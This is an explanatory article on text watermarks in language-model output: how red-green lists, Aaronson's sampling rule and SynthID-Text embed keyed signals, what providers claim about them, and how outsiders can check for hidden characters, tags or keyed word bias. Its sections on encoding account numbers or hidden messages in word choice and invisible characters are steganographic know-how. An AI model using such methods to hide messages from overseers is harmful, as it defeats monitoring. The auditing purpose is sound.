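# Hidden provider-controlled signals in model outputs and what users can verify

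## How a secret key can shape a model's choice of words

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. The company that runs one for the public, the provider, takes a user's prompt, computes a continuation one small piece at a time and sends back the result. For many of these pieces, the provider's software chooses randomly between several acceptable words, out of the user's sight. A provider can tie these choices to a secret number, called a key, so that the finished text carries a statistical pattern, called a watermark. Someone who holds the key can recognise the pattern, but to everyone else the text reads like any other.

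Since 2024, Google has watermarked the text output of its Gemini chatbot. On 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act began requiring providers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, and about 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice. On 14 August, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) described the watermark that future Claude models would carry. The law requires only a sign of AI origin, but the same control over word choice would let a provider encode an account number in a text, bias its content or hide a message in it. How much of this an auditor (anyone outside the provider who tests its output, including ordinary users) could discover depends on how the signal gets into the text.

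### Tokens, probabilities and random numbers

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 entries or more. In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka (2026) shows "The capital of Germany is" as five tokens, which the software handles as the numbers 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution.

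Anthropic's example of an open choice is the sentence "The weather today was cold and…". Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 25%, "gloomy" 12.5% and "damp" 12.5%, with everything else too improbable to matter. Ordinary software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. Each word is assigned a part of that range in proportion to its probability, so "grey" covers 0 to 0.5, "overcast" covers 0.5 to 0.75, and the other two share the rest. If the number is 0.62, the software adds "overcast" to the sentence, then repeats the process for the next token. This process, called sampling, is why the same prompt can produce a different response each time.

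Entropy measures, in bits, how much choice a distribution leaves. Each token contributes its probability times log₂(1/probability), so the weather sentence has 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. In "The ball rolls down the", the word "hill" has more than 99% of the probability. If "hill" had exactly 99% and one other word had the remaining 1%, the entropy would be 0.08 bits. A setting called temperature can raise entropy by flattening the distribution before a token is drawn, or lower it by sharpening the distribution.

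A provider can add a signal at three points in this process. After the model has chosen the words, the provider can insert marks such as invisible Unicode symbols or odd spaces, which anyone can find by checking the text character by character. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) recounts that users found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output in 2025, which OpenAI described as a byproduct of training. The provider can also change the probabilities before the draw, or leave them as they are and replace the random numbers that determine the choice. With these last two methods, the text contains only ordinary words.

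### Changing the probabilities: the red-green list

The best-known scheme that works on the probabilities comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. In its secret-key version, the provider's software goes through these steps before every token:

1. It takes the preceding token, or the last few, as the context, and feeds context and key into a function that returns a scrambled number. The same input always gives the same number.
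2. It uses that number to split the whole vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a fixed amount δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It recomputes the probabilities and samples as usual.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's probability by e^δ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. With δ = 2, a value from the paper's experiments, the factor is about 7.4. If "overcast" and "damp" are green in the weather sentence and "grey" and "gloomy" are red, "overcast" rises from 25% to 54% and "damp" from 12.5% to 27%, while "grey" falls from 50% to 15%. The split is different after another context, where "grey" may gain instead, so no single word appears suspiciously often across a long text. Adding δ has little effect when one token is nearly certain. If "hill" is red and the alternatives are all green, its probability only drops from 99% to about 93%.

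A keyed detector, a program that holds the key, needs neither the model nor the prompt. It rebuilds the lists from the text itself and counts the green tokens. Take lists that split the vocabulary in half, and a text of T tokens whose writer did not have the key. Each token is then green with probability ½, like a coin toss. The green count g has mean T/2 and variance T × ½ × ½ = T/4, which makes its standard deviation √T/2. The detector's score is the excess over the mean, in standard deviations:

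z = (g − T/2) / (√T/2)

Unmarked text scores around 0, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. If marked text averages 60% green tokens, then on average g = 0.6T and z = 0.1T / (√T/2) = 0.2√T, which reaches 2.33 at about 135 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. The green count varies from text to text, so around half of the marked texts of that length would still score below 2.33. Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer a threshold of z = 4, where the false-positive rate is 3 in 100,000, and a text with 60% green tokens needs 400 tokens to reach it. With only 55% green, even the 2.33 threshold takes about 540 tokens, because halving the excess over 50% quadruples the length required.

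In their experiments the excess was far larger than 10 points. They had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue news articles for 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary on the green list at each step and δ = 2. On average 159.5 of the 200 tokens were green, which gives a z of about 8.4, and 98.4% of the texts passed z = 4. Most of the misses were low-entropy passages, often memorised text.

The coin-toss assumption can fail when a text repeats itself. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name twenty times contains twenty green tokens from a single toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated sequence only once.

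### Replacing the random numbers

The red-green list changes the model's word probabilities. In the weather sentence, it made "grey", the most likely word, less likely. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), Aaronson had already described a way to avoid this, which he developed as a theoretical computer scientist on leave at OpenAI. The software leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and draws its random numbers from a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

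Aaronson explained the rule on the podcast AXRP (2023). The function turns the context and each candidate token i into a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. If the model gives that token probability pᵢ, the software picks the token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ). For example, if the function returns 0.4 for "grey", 0.9 for "overcast", 0.8 for "gloomy" and 0.3 for "damp", and the powers 1/pᵢ are 2, 4, 8 and 8, the results are 0.16, 0.66, 0.17 and almost nothing, so the software picks "overcast". An unlikely token has a high power, so it can be picked only if its r is very close to 1.

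The exponent 1/pᵢ ensures that token i is chosen with probability pᵢ, as in ordinary sampling. For a uniformly random rᵢ, the chance that rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is below x is x^pᵢ, so its density at x is pᵢ·x^(pᵢ−1). The chance that the values for all the other tokens are below x is x raised to the sum of their probabilities, which is x^(1−pᵢ). The product of these two expressions is pᵢ for every x between 0 and 1, and integrating over that range gives a probability of pᵢ that token i has the highest value.

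To detect the mark, a program with the key recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1−r)). An unmarked token contributes 1 on average. The "overcast" above, with r = 0.9, contributes 2.3, and over many keys a marked token from the weather distribution averages 1.95. Aaronson told AXRP that the number of tokens needed for confident detection grows with one over the square of the average entropy, so low-entropy text needs many more tokens. The number grows only with the logarithm of the confidence required, so raising the confidence takes relatively few extra tokens.

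Both Aaronson's rule and the red-green list take their randomness from the context. A longer context repeats less often, but changing one word then spoils the signal at more of the later positions, because more of their contexts include that word. Aaronson's prototype worked on sequences of five tokens.

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that doesn't depend on the context. Its key is a long list of n random numbers. Each response starts at a random place in the list and uses the numbers in order, returning to the start after the last one. In one of the paper's two versions, each number picks a token from the line of tokens as in ordinary sampling, except that the key also shuffles the order of the tokens along the line. The detector slides the text along the list to find the best fit, allowing for insertions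 and deletions. With the stronger version, a variant of Aaronson's rule, the researchers could detect marked text from two open models using 35 tokens, even after random edits to 40 to 50% of the tokens.

The weakness of this fixed-sampling approach is that its list has only n starting places. The same prompt from the same starting place always gives the same response. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* that a prompt can therefore have at most n different responses under fixed settings. Starting places begin to repeat after roughly √n responses. A longer list delays the repeats but gives the detector more places to search.

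### SynthID-Text's tournament

Gemini uses a scheme called SynthID-Text, and Claude uses a modified form of it. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe the scheme in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Aaronson regards it as extremely similar to his own proposal, which OpenAI never deployed (*Theory and AI Alignment*). The software hashes the last four tokens together with the key to produce a seed. It uses the seed to compute several scores, called g-values, for each candidate token. Each score is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The software then draws candidates from the next-token distribution and lets them compete in pairs. Round one uses the first score, round two uses the second, and so on, with ties settled at random.

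A tournament of three rounds needs 2³ = 8 candidates. Suppose that for the weather sentence the key and context produce these scores:

| Token | Probability | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| overcast | 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| gloomy | 12.5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| damp | 12.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Eight draws from the distribution might give "grey" four times, "overcast" twice, and "gloomy" and "damp" once each. The software pairs them at random:

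- **Round 1.** "Overcast" beats "grey", "gloomy" beats "grey", "grey" meets itself and goes through, and "overcast" beats "damp".
- **Round 2.** "Overcast" and "gloomy" both score 0, and a coin toss sends "overcast" through. "Grey" beats the other "overcast".
- **Round 3.** "Overcast" beats "grey" and becomes the next token.

The winning token's scores are 1, 0 and 1, which average ⅔, while tokens in unmarked text average ½. The detector recomputes the scores for every token in a text and takes their mean. The longer the text, the less likely an average above ½ is to have arisen by luck. Dathathri and colleagues mostly use 30 rounds. Each round adds evidence but also uses up some of the entropy, so later rounds contribute less.

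A short formula shows what the tournament does to the odds. Write b(x) for a token's score in a round and B for the total probability of all tokens that score 1. After one round of pairs, a token with probability p(x) has probability

p(x) × (1 + b(x) − B)

In round one B is 0.375, so "overcast" goes from 25% to 41% and "grey" from 50% to 31%. Applying the formula three times gives "overcast" 47%, "grey" 35%, and "gloomy" and "damp" about 9% each. For this key and this context, the tournament raises the probability of certain words much as a green list does. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) describes it as a red-green scheme whose boosts vary in size. These boosts cancel when averaged over all possible keys, because a random score and B both average ½, so the bracket averages 1 and the result is the original p(x).

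The published method also uses repeated-context masking to keep the text from falling into loops, which can happen when the same four tokens occur twice in a response and produce the same seed and the same favoured tokens. The software records the contexts it has already used, and when one recurs, it switches the watermark off for that token and samples normally. In most of the paper's experiments, the record covers a single response. Longer records are possible, but they weaken detection and require more computation.

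### What "distortion-free" promises

A watermark is distortion-free if, for any prompt x and complete response y, the average of P(y | x, k) over keys k equals the probability that the unmarked model assigns to y. Dathathri and colleagues call this single-sequence non-distortion, and distinguish it from a weaker property that covers only one token at a time and a stronger one that covers several responses together. Tournaments with two competitors per match have the one-token property, and adding masking gives them the single-response property too. Tournaments with more than two competitors per match give a stronger signal but have neither property.

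Researchers use "distortion-free" to mean different guarantees. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, calls Aaronson's rule distortion-free because each token comes out with the right probability. Kuditipudi and colleagues do not call it distortion-free, because repeated contexts within a response bring back the same random numbers. They report that the effect is noticeable with prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies. Both are right about the mathematics, so a provider that calls its watermark distortion-free tells users little unless it specifies which guarantee it means.

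Even the guarantee for a single response holds only on average over keys, and a provider may use one key for months. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) states that, for Aaronson's rule and for sampling along a line, the distortion is zero on average over keys but never zero for a particular key. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) raises the same objection for keys that repeat.

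A user who sends the weather prompt once and gets "overcast" has seen nothing unusual, but one who sends it a thousand times, with the same key and the same four tokens before the gap, should see "overcast" about 470 times instead of 250. The record lasts for only one response, so it has no effect across responses. With Aaronson's rule in its plain form, the answer would be "overcast" all thousand times. Sander and colleagues note that regenerating the same prompt under that rule always gives identical text. Aaronson told AXRP that a user would have to break the pseudorandom function to notice his watermark, which is true only for text in which no context repeats. To avoid identical outputs, Sander and colleagues alternate at random between two keys, and Aaronson suggested mixing in some true randomness. Presence tests, which look for a watermark without the key, exploit this kind of repetition.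 Undetectable watermarks are meant to withstand any efficient test of this kind.

To test whether SynthID-Text harms quality, Google compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points, well within chance. Google ran the test on its own traffic and published only totals. The result is good evidence that users did not find the answers worse, but it does not show how the watermark affects responses to repeated prompts. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their configuration makes responses somewhat less varied.

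### Where there is little choice there is little signal

All of these schemes depend on entropy, the uncertainty in the model's choice of the next token. If the text so far is "2 + 2 =" and all eight candidates in a tournament are "4", then "4" wins whatever its scores, and the token provides no evidence of a watermark. Anthropic gives the similar example of a sentence about Newton's book, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Kuditipudi and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is deterministic, no distortion-free watermark can be detected in its text. A red-green list with a very large δ could watermark such passages, but only by making the model write something wrong.

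Factual answers, quotations and code therefore carry much less signal per token than essays. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source SynthID-Text on two public models and found that detection on code was close to chance. Proofread text also carries little signal, because only the few words the model changed can hold the watermark. Short texts have too few tokens for reliable detection, even when the model can choose freely among words. A 20-token reply with 60% green tokens scores z = 0.9, and even an all-green text needs 16 tokens to reach z = 4.

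How reliably the mark can be detected also depends on the model and its settings. Dathathri and colleagues observe that larger models tend to have lower entropy, meaning less uncertainty about the next token, and that training on human feedback can lower it further. Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable for several older Claude models when a developer changes the temperature or related sampling settings. Failure to detect a mark is therefore weak evidence that a short or exact text came from a person.

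### Four uses of the same control

**Origin** is the use the law addresses. The provider uses one key for all users, and the watermark is zero-bit, meaning a detector can report only whether it is present.

A small change lets a watermark identify the customer. A multi-bit watermark carries a message such as an account number. Even a zero-bit watermark would work if each customer had a separate key, because the provider could try each key to see which fits.

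**Steering** is an undisclosed bias in what the output says or recommends. A green list changes with every context, so its effects on word choice average out over a long text. A provider would need no key to raise the logits of one company's name in every answer about what to buy, and the effect would always favor that company.

**A hidden message** can be encoded in the model's random word choices. In the weather sentence, "grey" has a probability of exactly one half, so a sender could write "grey" for a 0 and draw one of the other three words for a 1. The bits of a well-encrypted message look like coin tosses, so the words would keep their normal frequencies. In this simple form, the recipient needs the same model and the same prompt to tell which words stand for which bit, and a single edit early in the text can garble everything after it.

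## Listing the provider's claims and checking those that need no access

An audit starts with a list of the provider's statements, quoted and dated, along with the evidence that would settle each one. Exact wording matters because a promise about what a detector reports is narrower than a promise about what the watermark contains. Dates matter because providers rewrite the pages where these statements appear. Settling most of the statements requires the provider's help, but anyone can check a few in minutes.

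### Who marks text in December 2026

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 and has released SynthID-Text as open-source software, but it can only detect watermarks made with a key the user has. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no public tool can test the deployed systems.

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide, in its own apps, through its programming interface (API) and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Users cannot switch the watermark off. In August, Anthropic explained that it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. The early December version of Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page, has a table of 19 models with text watermarks:

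| Text watermark | Claude models |
|---|---|
| No exception listed | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5 |
| May be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature, top_p or top_k | Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6; Haiku 4.5 |

The settings top_p and top_k restrict the random draw to the most probable tokens.

In August, OpenAI's watermarking still focused mainly on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, dated 5 October 2026, introduced a text watermark called textGrain. OpenAI planned to add it over the following weeks to text that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex write for eligible users in the EU. Elsewhere, ChatGPT text stays unmarked by default. API customers in any country can switch the watermark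 on for certain models. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, notes that OpenAI named neither those models nor the criteria for eligible text.

An announced watermark may not have reached users yet. Hamamoto (2026) could not confirm on 6 November that textGrain had reached individual ChatGPT users (*How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*). Hamamoto also found no help page describing a text watermark for Grok, xAI's chatbot. xAI was missing from the European Commission's list of signatories to the EU code in late September, though signing the code does not prove that a company marks text.

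### How Anthropic's account changed

An auditor should keep dated copies of a provider's pages because they can change, as Anthropic's help page did. In the first version, which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reproduced on 11 August, Anthropic described how it was "planning" to meet its commitments and promised marks on new models from launch, but did not name a watermarking method. Three days later, Anthropic identified the method as a version of SynthID-Text and promised a detection API "soon".

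By 10 November, Anthropic had opened a private preview of the detector, and its table showed text watermarks for 14 models. By early December, around the 2 December deadline for older models, it had added five more: Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The warning about sampling settings, which had covered only Sonnet 4.6, now covered six models. By December, Anthropic had also narrowed the detector's stated availability from "enterprises" that needed to check their own Claude output to "select enterprises".

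In November, an auditor could still use Opus 4.6 as a control, meaning a comparison known to lack the signal, because Anthropic did not yet list it as marked. By December, every Claude model in the table had a text watermark, so text saved from Opus 4.6 before the change is more useful for comparison than anything the model writes now.

The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reported in August that Anthropic would publish technical documentation on how third parties could detect its marks. In December, Anthropic was still promising more detailed technical guidance "as it becomes available".

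### What the companies promise

**Identity.** Anthropic's August article contains the strongest promise, that the watermark "can’t be traced to a specific person, organization, or chat". Anthropic adds that "nothing in the watermark, or its key" would let anyone recover information about the user. The mention of the key matters because a provider could identify people by using a separate key for each customer, without putting an account number in the text. Anthropic's wording appears to rule that out. The help page has no equivalent promise about the text watermark, so an auditor should record the August article as the source of the promise.

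OpenAI's best-reported promise is about its detector, which, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and does not identify the user or reveal prompts. A detector could keep that promise even if the watermark contained an account number, by leaving the number out of its report. Hamamoto summarises OpenAI's position more broadly, as a claim that the watermark itself cannot identify the user. An auditor should list these two claims separately.

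For Google, Nemecek and colleagues find the promise only implicit in the published method, which puts no user information into the text.

**Quality.** Anthropic denies "any practical impact on the quality or content of Claude’s outputs". It cites internal tests, without giving figures, and Google's experiment on Gemini, a different model. OpenAI published benchmark results for watermarked and unwatermarked output. It also says textGrain "matched or exceeded the performance of other approaches we tested", but Rijo found no figures for those comparisons.

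**Detection.** Anthropic offers its detector to the select enterprises and to eligible regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. On its help pages, OpenAI invites applications from institutions that study text provenance or detection, and decides case by case. Its named research partners include John Thickstun and Martin Vechev, who co-wrote some of the watermarking papers described above. OpenAI said it kept the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

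An ordinary user has no official way to check a paragraph for a watermark. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026), Aaronson says he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. Even if users had access to a detector, a positive result would show only that the model was probably involved. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

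### Which claims an outsider can settle

Nemecek and colleagues collected twelve assertions from the dispute that followed Anthropic's announcement. Users complained that the watermark lowered quality, secretly identified them, was easy to remove and was impossible to remove. Five assertions were assurances from providers, one was a limitation Anthropic had admitted, and two were concerns OpenAI had raised in 2024. The researchers made no attempt to measure how common each view was. They sorted the assertions by the evidence needed to settle them:

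- **Publicly testable:** public tools and models are enough.
- **Needs the provider's cooperation:** only the provider can supply the evidence, such as answers to the same prompts with the watermark on and off.
- **Needs new institutions:** no outside experiment is enough, and the independent auditors or shared standards that could settle the question do not exist yet.

Some claims fall into more than one group, because evidence about a published method is not evidence about a deployment. The table below sorts the main claims into these groups.

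| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden characters or extra tokens | Character scan and token counts | Anyone, on the deployed system |
| No practical effect on quality | Matched answers, watermark on and off | Anyone for the method; the provider for the deployment |
| Survives light editing but not a full rewrite | Edited texts and a detector that reports scores | Anyone for the method; the provider for the deployment |
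| Human text edited by the model can test positive | The deployed detector, run on such text | The provider, until outsiders get a detector with scores |
| False positives stay rare across millions of texts | The detector's settings and its error rates at that scale | The provider, together with new institutions |
| No identifying information | An audit of how the provider assigns keys | A new auditing institution |

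Anyone can run the open-source SynthID-Text on a public model with their own key and measure its effect on quality. Nemecek and colleagues did this and found little or no effect on prose. But Anthropic uses "a version of" the method and has not published its settings. It could run more or fewer tournament rounds than the published default, or keep a record of used contexts for longer than one response. It could also switch the watermark off when entropy falls below a threshold. Anthropic writes that the watermark "isn’t applied" where code requires one exact term, which could describe such a threshold or just how a tournament ordinarily behaves when every candidate is the same token. An auditor cannot determine which from tests of the public software.

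When Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September, no provider had released matched outputs and users could not disable a deployed watermark. OpenAI's API option, announced in October, should let a customer send the same prompts with the watermark on and off, which moves the quality claim for those API models towards the first group in this sorting. The customer still has to trust that the "off" setting disables the watermark and that ChatGPT uses the same settings as the API.

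The other entry is identity. If a watermark repeatedly favours the same words, comparing many answers from different accounts could reveal whether they share a key. The researchers' statement that no external test can distinguish a single shared key from separate customer keys is too strong for such a watermark. In the weather example, two accounts with the same key would both get "overcast" unusually often, while answers to accounts with different keys would usually favour different words. Ruling out a key that the provider uses only for a few selected people would still require an audit of the keys.

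### Scanning for hidden characters

Users can check the claim about hidden characters without a key or statistics. Computers store each character as a number, called a code point, usually written in hexadecimal after "U+", so capital A is U+0041. Ordinary English letters, digits, punctuation and spaces have code points from 32 to 126 in decimal, a range called printable ASCII. Unicode, the worldwide character standard, also includes characters with no visible shape and several kinds of space that look alike on a screen.

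This short Python program lists everything outside the ordinary range:

```python
import unicodedata

for position, character in enumerate(text):
    number = ord(character)
    if number < 32 or number > 126:
        name = unicodedata.name(character, "unnamed")
        print(position, f"U+{number:04X}", name)
```

Suppose a model returns "It is 40 km to Graz." The sentence appears to have 20 characters, including spaces, but the program reads 21 and prints two lines:

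```text
8 U+202F NARROW NO-BREAK SPACE
14 U+200B ZERO WIDTH SPACE
```

Python counts positions from 0, so the first line refers to the space between "40" and "km". That character has a legitimate use here, which is to keep a number and its unit on the same line. The second character comes after "to" and has no width. It can mark a permitted line break in languages written without spaces, but it has no obvious purpose here.

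As few as four invisible characters could identify an account. A provider with a billion accounts needs 30 bits to number them, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. If one invisible character stands for 0 and another for 1, the number takes 30 characters. Unicode also has 256 characters called variation selectors, which normally change the appearance of the character before them and can be invisible where they have no effect. Each can represent eight bits, so four can number 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, accounts.

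The odd characters do not even have to differ from one another, because their positions can carry the number. A text of 1,000 characters has roughly 170 spaces. Replacing five of them with no-break spaces can be done in

170 × 169 × 168 × 167 × 166 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 1.1 billion

ways, one for each account. An auditor who finds five identical odd spaces in a page of text should therefore record where they are before deleting them.

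Most unusual characters are harmless. The program also flags line breaks, curly quotation marks, dashes and accented letters. Some emoji contain an invisible joining character, Persian spelling uses a zero-width character, and French typography puts no-break spaces before certain punctuation marks. A model may also repeat odd characters from the user's prompt. Copying from a web page can add no-break spaces from the page's formatting, so it is best to scan the raw API response.

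A positive result can be hard to interpret, as with the invisible characters in ChatGPT's 2025 output. OpenAI said they were a byproduct of training, and Nemecek and colleagues report no outside test of that explanation. It is plausible because a model can learn to produce unusual characters just as it learns to produce commas, without the provider inserting anything afterwards.

An auditor could test whether characters in the output come from a typographic habit by sending the same prompts many times from two accounts. If they do, they should appear in similar places for both accounts, for example between numbers and units. A simple code identifying the account would repeat across one account's responses and differ between accounts. This test would miss a code that the provider encrypted differently for each response, because the characters' positions would look random in both accounts.

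*Where an AI Watermark Can Hide in Plain Text* (Magnus, 2026) reports a scan of Claude's output that found only printable ASCII. Magnus, an AI assistant, did not name the model or say how many responses it scanned. The scan dates from 11 August, three days before Anthropic wrote that "future" Claude models would carry the watermark, so the text was probably unmarked. Nemecek and colleagues also report that users' inspections agree with Anthropic's claim. Repeating the scan on a listed model, with a few hundred responses from more than one account, would give much better evidence than a single clean response.

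### File metadata, links and billed tokens

Claude attaches hidden signed records called Content Credentials to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images. The records use C2PA, a shared format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. According to OpenAI's help pages, such a record can include the tool that made a file, the creation time and other details of its history. The digital signature lets a reader confirm who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it since.

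Anthropic has a free checker for its own credentials, and any tool that supports C2PA can read them. OpenAI's public checker works on images, audio files and PDFs, and it also looks for SynthID watermarks.

Anthropic states that its file credential contains no identifying information, which an auditor can test by reading the record directly. The best approach is to make the same kind of file from two accounts and compare every field. A user name or account number would be obvious. A creation time exact to the second and any long identifier that looks random also matter because, although neither identifies anyone to an outsider, a provider that logged them could match the file to an account.

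A missing metadata record proves little about a file's origin. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that a screenshot, an upload or a change of format can remove the metadata. OpenAI also puts a SynthID watermark in the pixels of its images, so a signal may remain even after the metadata is deleted.

Links can carry visible tags, usually after a question mark in the address. In a reference list in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), the link to a Google blog post ends with a "utm_source" tag naming ChatGPT's website. Website owners use such tags to see where their visitors come from. The tag suggests that someone copied the link from ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT wrote the document.

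That tag would be the same for every user. A string of random-looking letters and digits would be more worrying because it could be different for each user. With 26 capitals, 26 small letters and ten digits, six characters allow 62⁶, or about 57 billion, combinations. An auditor can request the same link from two accounts and compare the tags. Deleting everything from the question mark onwards usually removes the tags, though some sites need part of that text to open the right page.

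To test Anthropic's claim that watermarking uses no extra tokens, a developer can compare the output tokens on the bill with a count of the tokens in the visible answer. Hidden reasoning and calls to outside tools also use tokens, so the developer should switch both off where possible. A small gap that stays the same for short and long answers probably comes from formatting, such as a token that ends the response, but a gap that grows with the length of the answer needs an explanation. If a provider hid 30 invisible characters in an answer with 300 visible tokens and charged at least one token for each character, the bill would show at least 330 tokens.

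This comparison mostly protects customers from paying for hidden material. The provider supplies the bill and often the counting tool, so it could add characters after generation without charging for them, though the character scan would still find them.

### What ordinary characters can still carry

Converting a text to plain ASCII and replacing every unusual space removes any code hidden in invisible characters. This doesn't change the words, so Gemini's output could pass every character scan and still carry a watermark in its word choice.

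Ordinary word choices can also encode an account number. The choice in the weather sentence had 1.75 bits of entropy, so 18 choices with the same entropy would have 31.5 bits, slightly more than the 30 needed to number a billion accounts. A real scheme would need more text to tolerate editing and to let a detector read the number without the original prompt, but a few paragraphs could be enough. Visible formatting can carry more bits, for instance through the choice between "it is" and "it's" or between a comma and a dash.

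A clean scan is good evidence for Anthropic's narrow claim that its text contains no hidden characters, but it doesn't test the broader claim that nobody can trace the text to a user. Testing that requires examining the words themselves, particularly whether a model prefers the same words in the same context more often than expected by chance.

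## Testing for a watermark with prompts alone

A keyed watermark favours the same words whenever the same context recurs, as with "overcast" in the weather example. An auditor usually has no unmarked version of the model to measure this bias against, so a presence test compares the model's answers with one another.

Gloaguen and colleagues designed three tests for the presence of a watermark: one for red-green schemes, one for watermarks that use a fixed list of random numbers, and one for watermarks that store used contexts from one query to the next. The auditor only sends prompts and reads the replies, without setting the temperature or seeing any probabilities. Each test produces a p-value, the probability that an unmarked model would give a result at least as extreme.

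### Collecting a grid of answers

The red-green test uses a prompt like this one:

```text
Complete the sentence "I ate 3333" using a random word from: [peaches, plums, cherries, apricots]
```

The prompt also gives a sample answer that ends in a fruit outside the list, so that the sample does not influence the choice. A typical reply is "I ate 3333 plums". If each digit is one token and the watermark's context is four tokens long, the context for the fruit is "3333", and "I ate" falls outside it. Because the digit repeats, a shorter context would also contain only 3s, so for most schemes the auditor does not need to know the exact length.

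The full procedure, as Gloaguen and colleagues ran it, has eight steps:

1. Try different word lists until the model varies its choice. Take the most common word as the target, for example "plums".
2. Combine ten prefixes ("I ate", "I chose" and so on) with nine digits. This makes a grid of 90 cells, with prefixes as rows and contexts as columns. Collect 100 valid answers for each cell.
3. Convert the share p of "plums" in each cell to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). A share of 50% becomes 0 and a share of 10% becomes −2.2. A watermark's boost moves the logit by roughly the same amount whether the word was likely or unlikely to begin with.
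4. Subtract each row's median from the row. This removes any general liking for plums after "I ate".
5. Estimate the noise, σ̂. Calculate the variance along each row, take the median of the ten variances and then its square root.
6. Flag a cell as red if its value is below −1.96σ̂ and as green if it is above 1.96σ̂.
7. For each context, count the red cells and the green cells and keep the larger count. The statistic S is the largest of these nine counts minus the smallest.
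8. Shuffle the 90 logits around the grid 10,000 times and recalculate S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that reach the original S.

Because 10,000 shuffles are a sample of all possible shuffles, the researchers report the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for that share. The reported p-value is therefore 0.0005 even if no shuffle reaches the original S.

### Two small grids worked by hand

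Here is an invented grid with four prefixes and five contexts. Each number is the percentage of answers that were "plums".

| Prefix | 1111 | 2222 | 3333 | 4444 | 5555 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I ate | 50 | 55 | 10 | 45 | 50 |
| I chose | 40 | 45 | 8 | 40 | 35 |
| I picked | 60 | 55 | 15 | 60 | 65 |
| I took | 50 | 45 | 12 | 55 | 50 |

The logits in the first row are 0, 0.20, −2.20, −0.20 and 0, with a variance of 0.79. The other rows have variances of 0.68, 0.75 and 0.65. The median of the four variances is 0.72, so σ̂ is 0.85 and the cutoff is 1.96 × 0.85 = 1.66. After subtracting each row's median, the four cells under 3333 are −2.20, −2.04, −2.14 and −1.99, so all four are red. Every other cell is within 0.22 of zero. The context 3333 therefore has four red cells and the other contexts have none, which gives S = 4 − 0 = 4.

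Four red cells can be placed in a grid of 20 in 4,845 ways, and in only five of them do all four share a column. If the flags stayed with their cells, S would reach 4 in about one in a thousand shuffles. The real procedure recalculates the medians and σ̂ after each shuffle, so it needs a computer.

An unmarked model can have cells that are just as odd. The second grid contains the same numbers as the first, but in a different order within each of the last three rows:

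| Prefix | 1111 | 2222 | 3333 | 4444 | 5555 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I ate | 50 | 55 | 10 | 45 | 50 |
| I chose | 8 | 45 | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| I picked | 60 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 15 |
| I took | 50 | 12 | 45 | 55 | 50 |

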